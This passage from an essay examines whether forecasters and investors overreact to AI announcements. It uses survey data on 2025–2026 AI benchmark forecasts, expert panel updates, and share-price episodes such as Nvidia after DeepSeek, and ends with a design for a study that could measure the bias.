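In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast AI results for the end of 2025. OpenAI had announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, with large gains on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the forecasts and results. The last column divides the change the median forecaster expected by the actual change, so a figure above one means the forecaster expected too much progress.

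| Measure | Starting level | Median forecast | Result | Expected change ÷ actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.77 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
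| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.44 |

The median forecast was too low on five of the six measures, though only slightly on two of them. The revenue figure exaggerates the error because the starting level was several months out of date. From a more accurate starting level of $6.4 billion, revenue grew 4.8-fold, still well above the doubling or tripling that many forecasters assumed. The forecasters were unusually bullish about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so a general lack of interest in AI can't explain their errors.

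The overestimate for SWE-bench Verified is the most promising example of diagnostic overreaction. o3 had just raised the top score from 55% to 71.7%, and some forecasters argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. But o3 had also raised the top FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, a much larger proportional jump, and the median forecast for that benchmark was almost exactly right. An overreaction to o3 should have affected both forecasts. The survey also didn't collect forecasts both before and after the announcement, so nobody knows how much o3 changed them.

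Forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. Forecasters can underestimate what AI can do and still overestimate how strongly other people will react to it.

Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus that found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards expecting progress too soon. The tendency to underestimate progress may therefore be specific to the years since 2021, when progress was unusually fast. Repeated underestimates also don't show that people responded too weakly to each demonstration, because their initial forecasts may have been far too low.

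### Asking the same people again

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments), along with members of the public. Surveying the same panel repeatedly avoids the problem of a changing group of respondents. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with answers from April and May 2026. Participants rated AI's expected impact on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9.

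| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

These are small changes for nine months of rapid progress, but 15% of participants raised their rating by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point. A single θ can't explain why people who saw the same events changed their ratings in opposite directions, unless they interpreted the news differently. The comparison covers only two dates, so it can't show a reversal, and the outcome won't be known until 2040.

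The panel also forecast how long a software task the best AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The longest such task was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Within three weeks, AI had made 84% of the 1.9-hour gain that experts expected by the end of the year. Their forecast was almost certainly too low, although the survey measured what forecasters believed, not how they reacted to news.

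Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. If the news justified bringing forecasts of AI hacking ability forward by seven months, someone who brought theirs forward by 14 months had a θ of 1. Measuring θ for real people would require their forecasts from before and after the announcement, which the review doesn't include.

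At least some forecasters allowed for the jump. Surveys of Anthropic staff suggested that the speed-up in their coding from AI was doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to three and a half months because Mythos Preview was above the company's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo used five months in his own forecast. A diagnostic forecaster would instead be expected to treat the jump as more informative than it was.

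### Share prices

Markets might offer a better test, because investors have money at stake and prices change every second. The most famous case is Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. Its shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to show that a strong reasoning model needed far less computing power than investors had assumed.

| Date in 2025 | Nvidia closing price |
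|---|---|
| 24 January | $143 |
| 27 January | $118 |
| 28 January | $129 |
| 4 April | $94 |
| 25 June | $154 |

The shares regained 44% of the loss the next day. If that was the whole reversal of a diagnostic overreaction, θ ÷ (1 + θ) equals 0.44 and θ is about 0.8, close to the estimates for stock analysts. But the result depends on when the recovery is measured. In early April, after President Trump announced new tariffs, the shares were lower than on the day of the fall, so there was no reversal. By late June they had reached a record high, a larger recovery than the model allows, since a reversal should remove only the exaggerated part of the fall. Other news had by then moved the price too much to isolate the effect of DeepSeek.

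The timing doesn't fit the model well either. DeepSeek had released its reasoning model R1 a week before the fall, and had published the low training cost of an earlier model in December. A diagnostic investor who had read these announcements would have reacted then. Many investors probably noticed only when R1 became a major story, which suggests that information spread slowly or that investors responded to vivid coverage. The quick rebound is some evidence that investors overreacted, but not that representativeness was the cause.

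The right reaction is also unclear. Cheaper training could reduce demand for chips, or it could increase the use of AI enough to raise demand. Two investors with the same forecast of AI progress could therefore disagree about Nvidia's profits. Prices also depend on how much investors dislike risk, so a frightening day can lower a price without changing anyone's forecast.

In early February 2026, shares in several software and legal-information companies dropped sharply after Anthropic released plug-ins that let its Claude Cowork product take on legal and other office work. Investors may have exaggerated the threat or been late to recognise it. Later price moves would not by themselves show which, because a recovery could reflect good earnings and a further decline could reflect better AI. The falls are not evidence for either view without a separate estimate of how much the plug-ins should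 have changed expected profits.

Economists often study such episodes with event studies, which measure how far a share moves around an announcement compared with the rest of the market. An event study of model releases can show that investors reacted, but to find an overreaction, researchers must also follow the shares for weeks or months afterwards, and over that time ordinary volatility can hide a reversal. Suppose a share typically moves 3% a day, and investors overreact to each release by 5%, an excess that disappears over the next 60 trading days. Random movements over 60 days are typically about 23%, so a researcher would need about 86 independent releases before the average reversal was twice its standard error. There have not been that many major releases, and their 60-day windows overlap.

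### The data needed to estimate θ

These forecasting records were not designed to measure θ. The AI Digest survey asks about outcomes that will be known within a year, but it collects only one forecast per person. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people more than once, but it waited about nine months to repeat a question. Metaculus has frequent readings of its median forecast, but the group of people behind that median changes.

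A better study would combine these features. Researchers would choose scheduled model releases in advance and ask the same people to forecast what a benchmark score would be on a fixed date. They would ask shortly before each release, the day after, and a month later, and would need each person's answers, not only the median. They could then check the forecasts against the actual score and use the third forecast to detect any reversal. The same study could include the test with reminders of an older outlook.

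Finding enough separate pieces of news would be harder than finding participants. If θ is 0.5, successive revisions should have a correlation of −0.3, and researchers would need about 85 independent pairs of revisions for an 80% chance of detecting it. With one important release a month, collecting them would take seven years. Adding thousands of forecasters would not shorten this much, because they would all be responding to the same releases. Researchers could go faster by asking about many abilities that improve at different times, such as mathematics, robotics and medical diagnosis.
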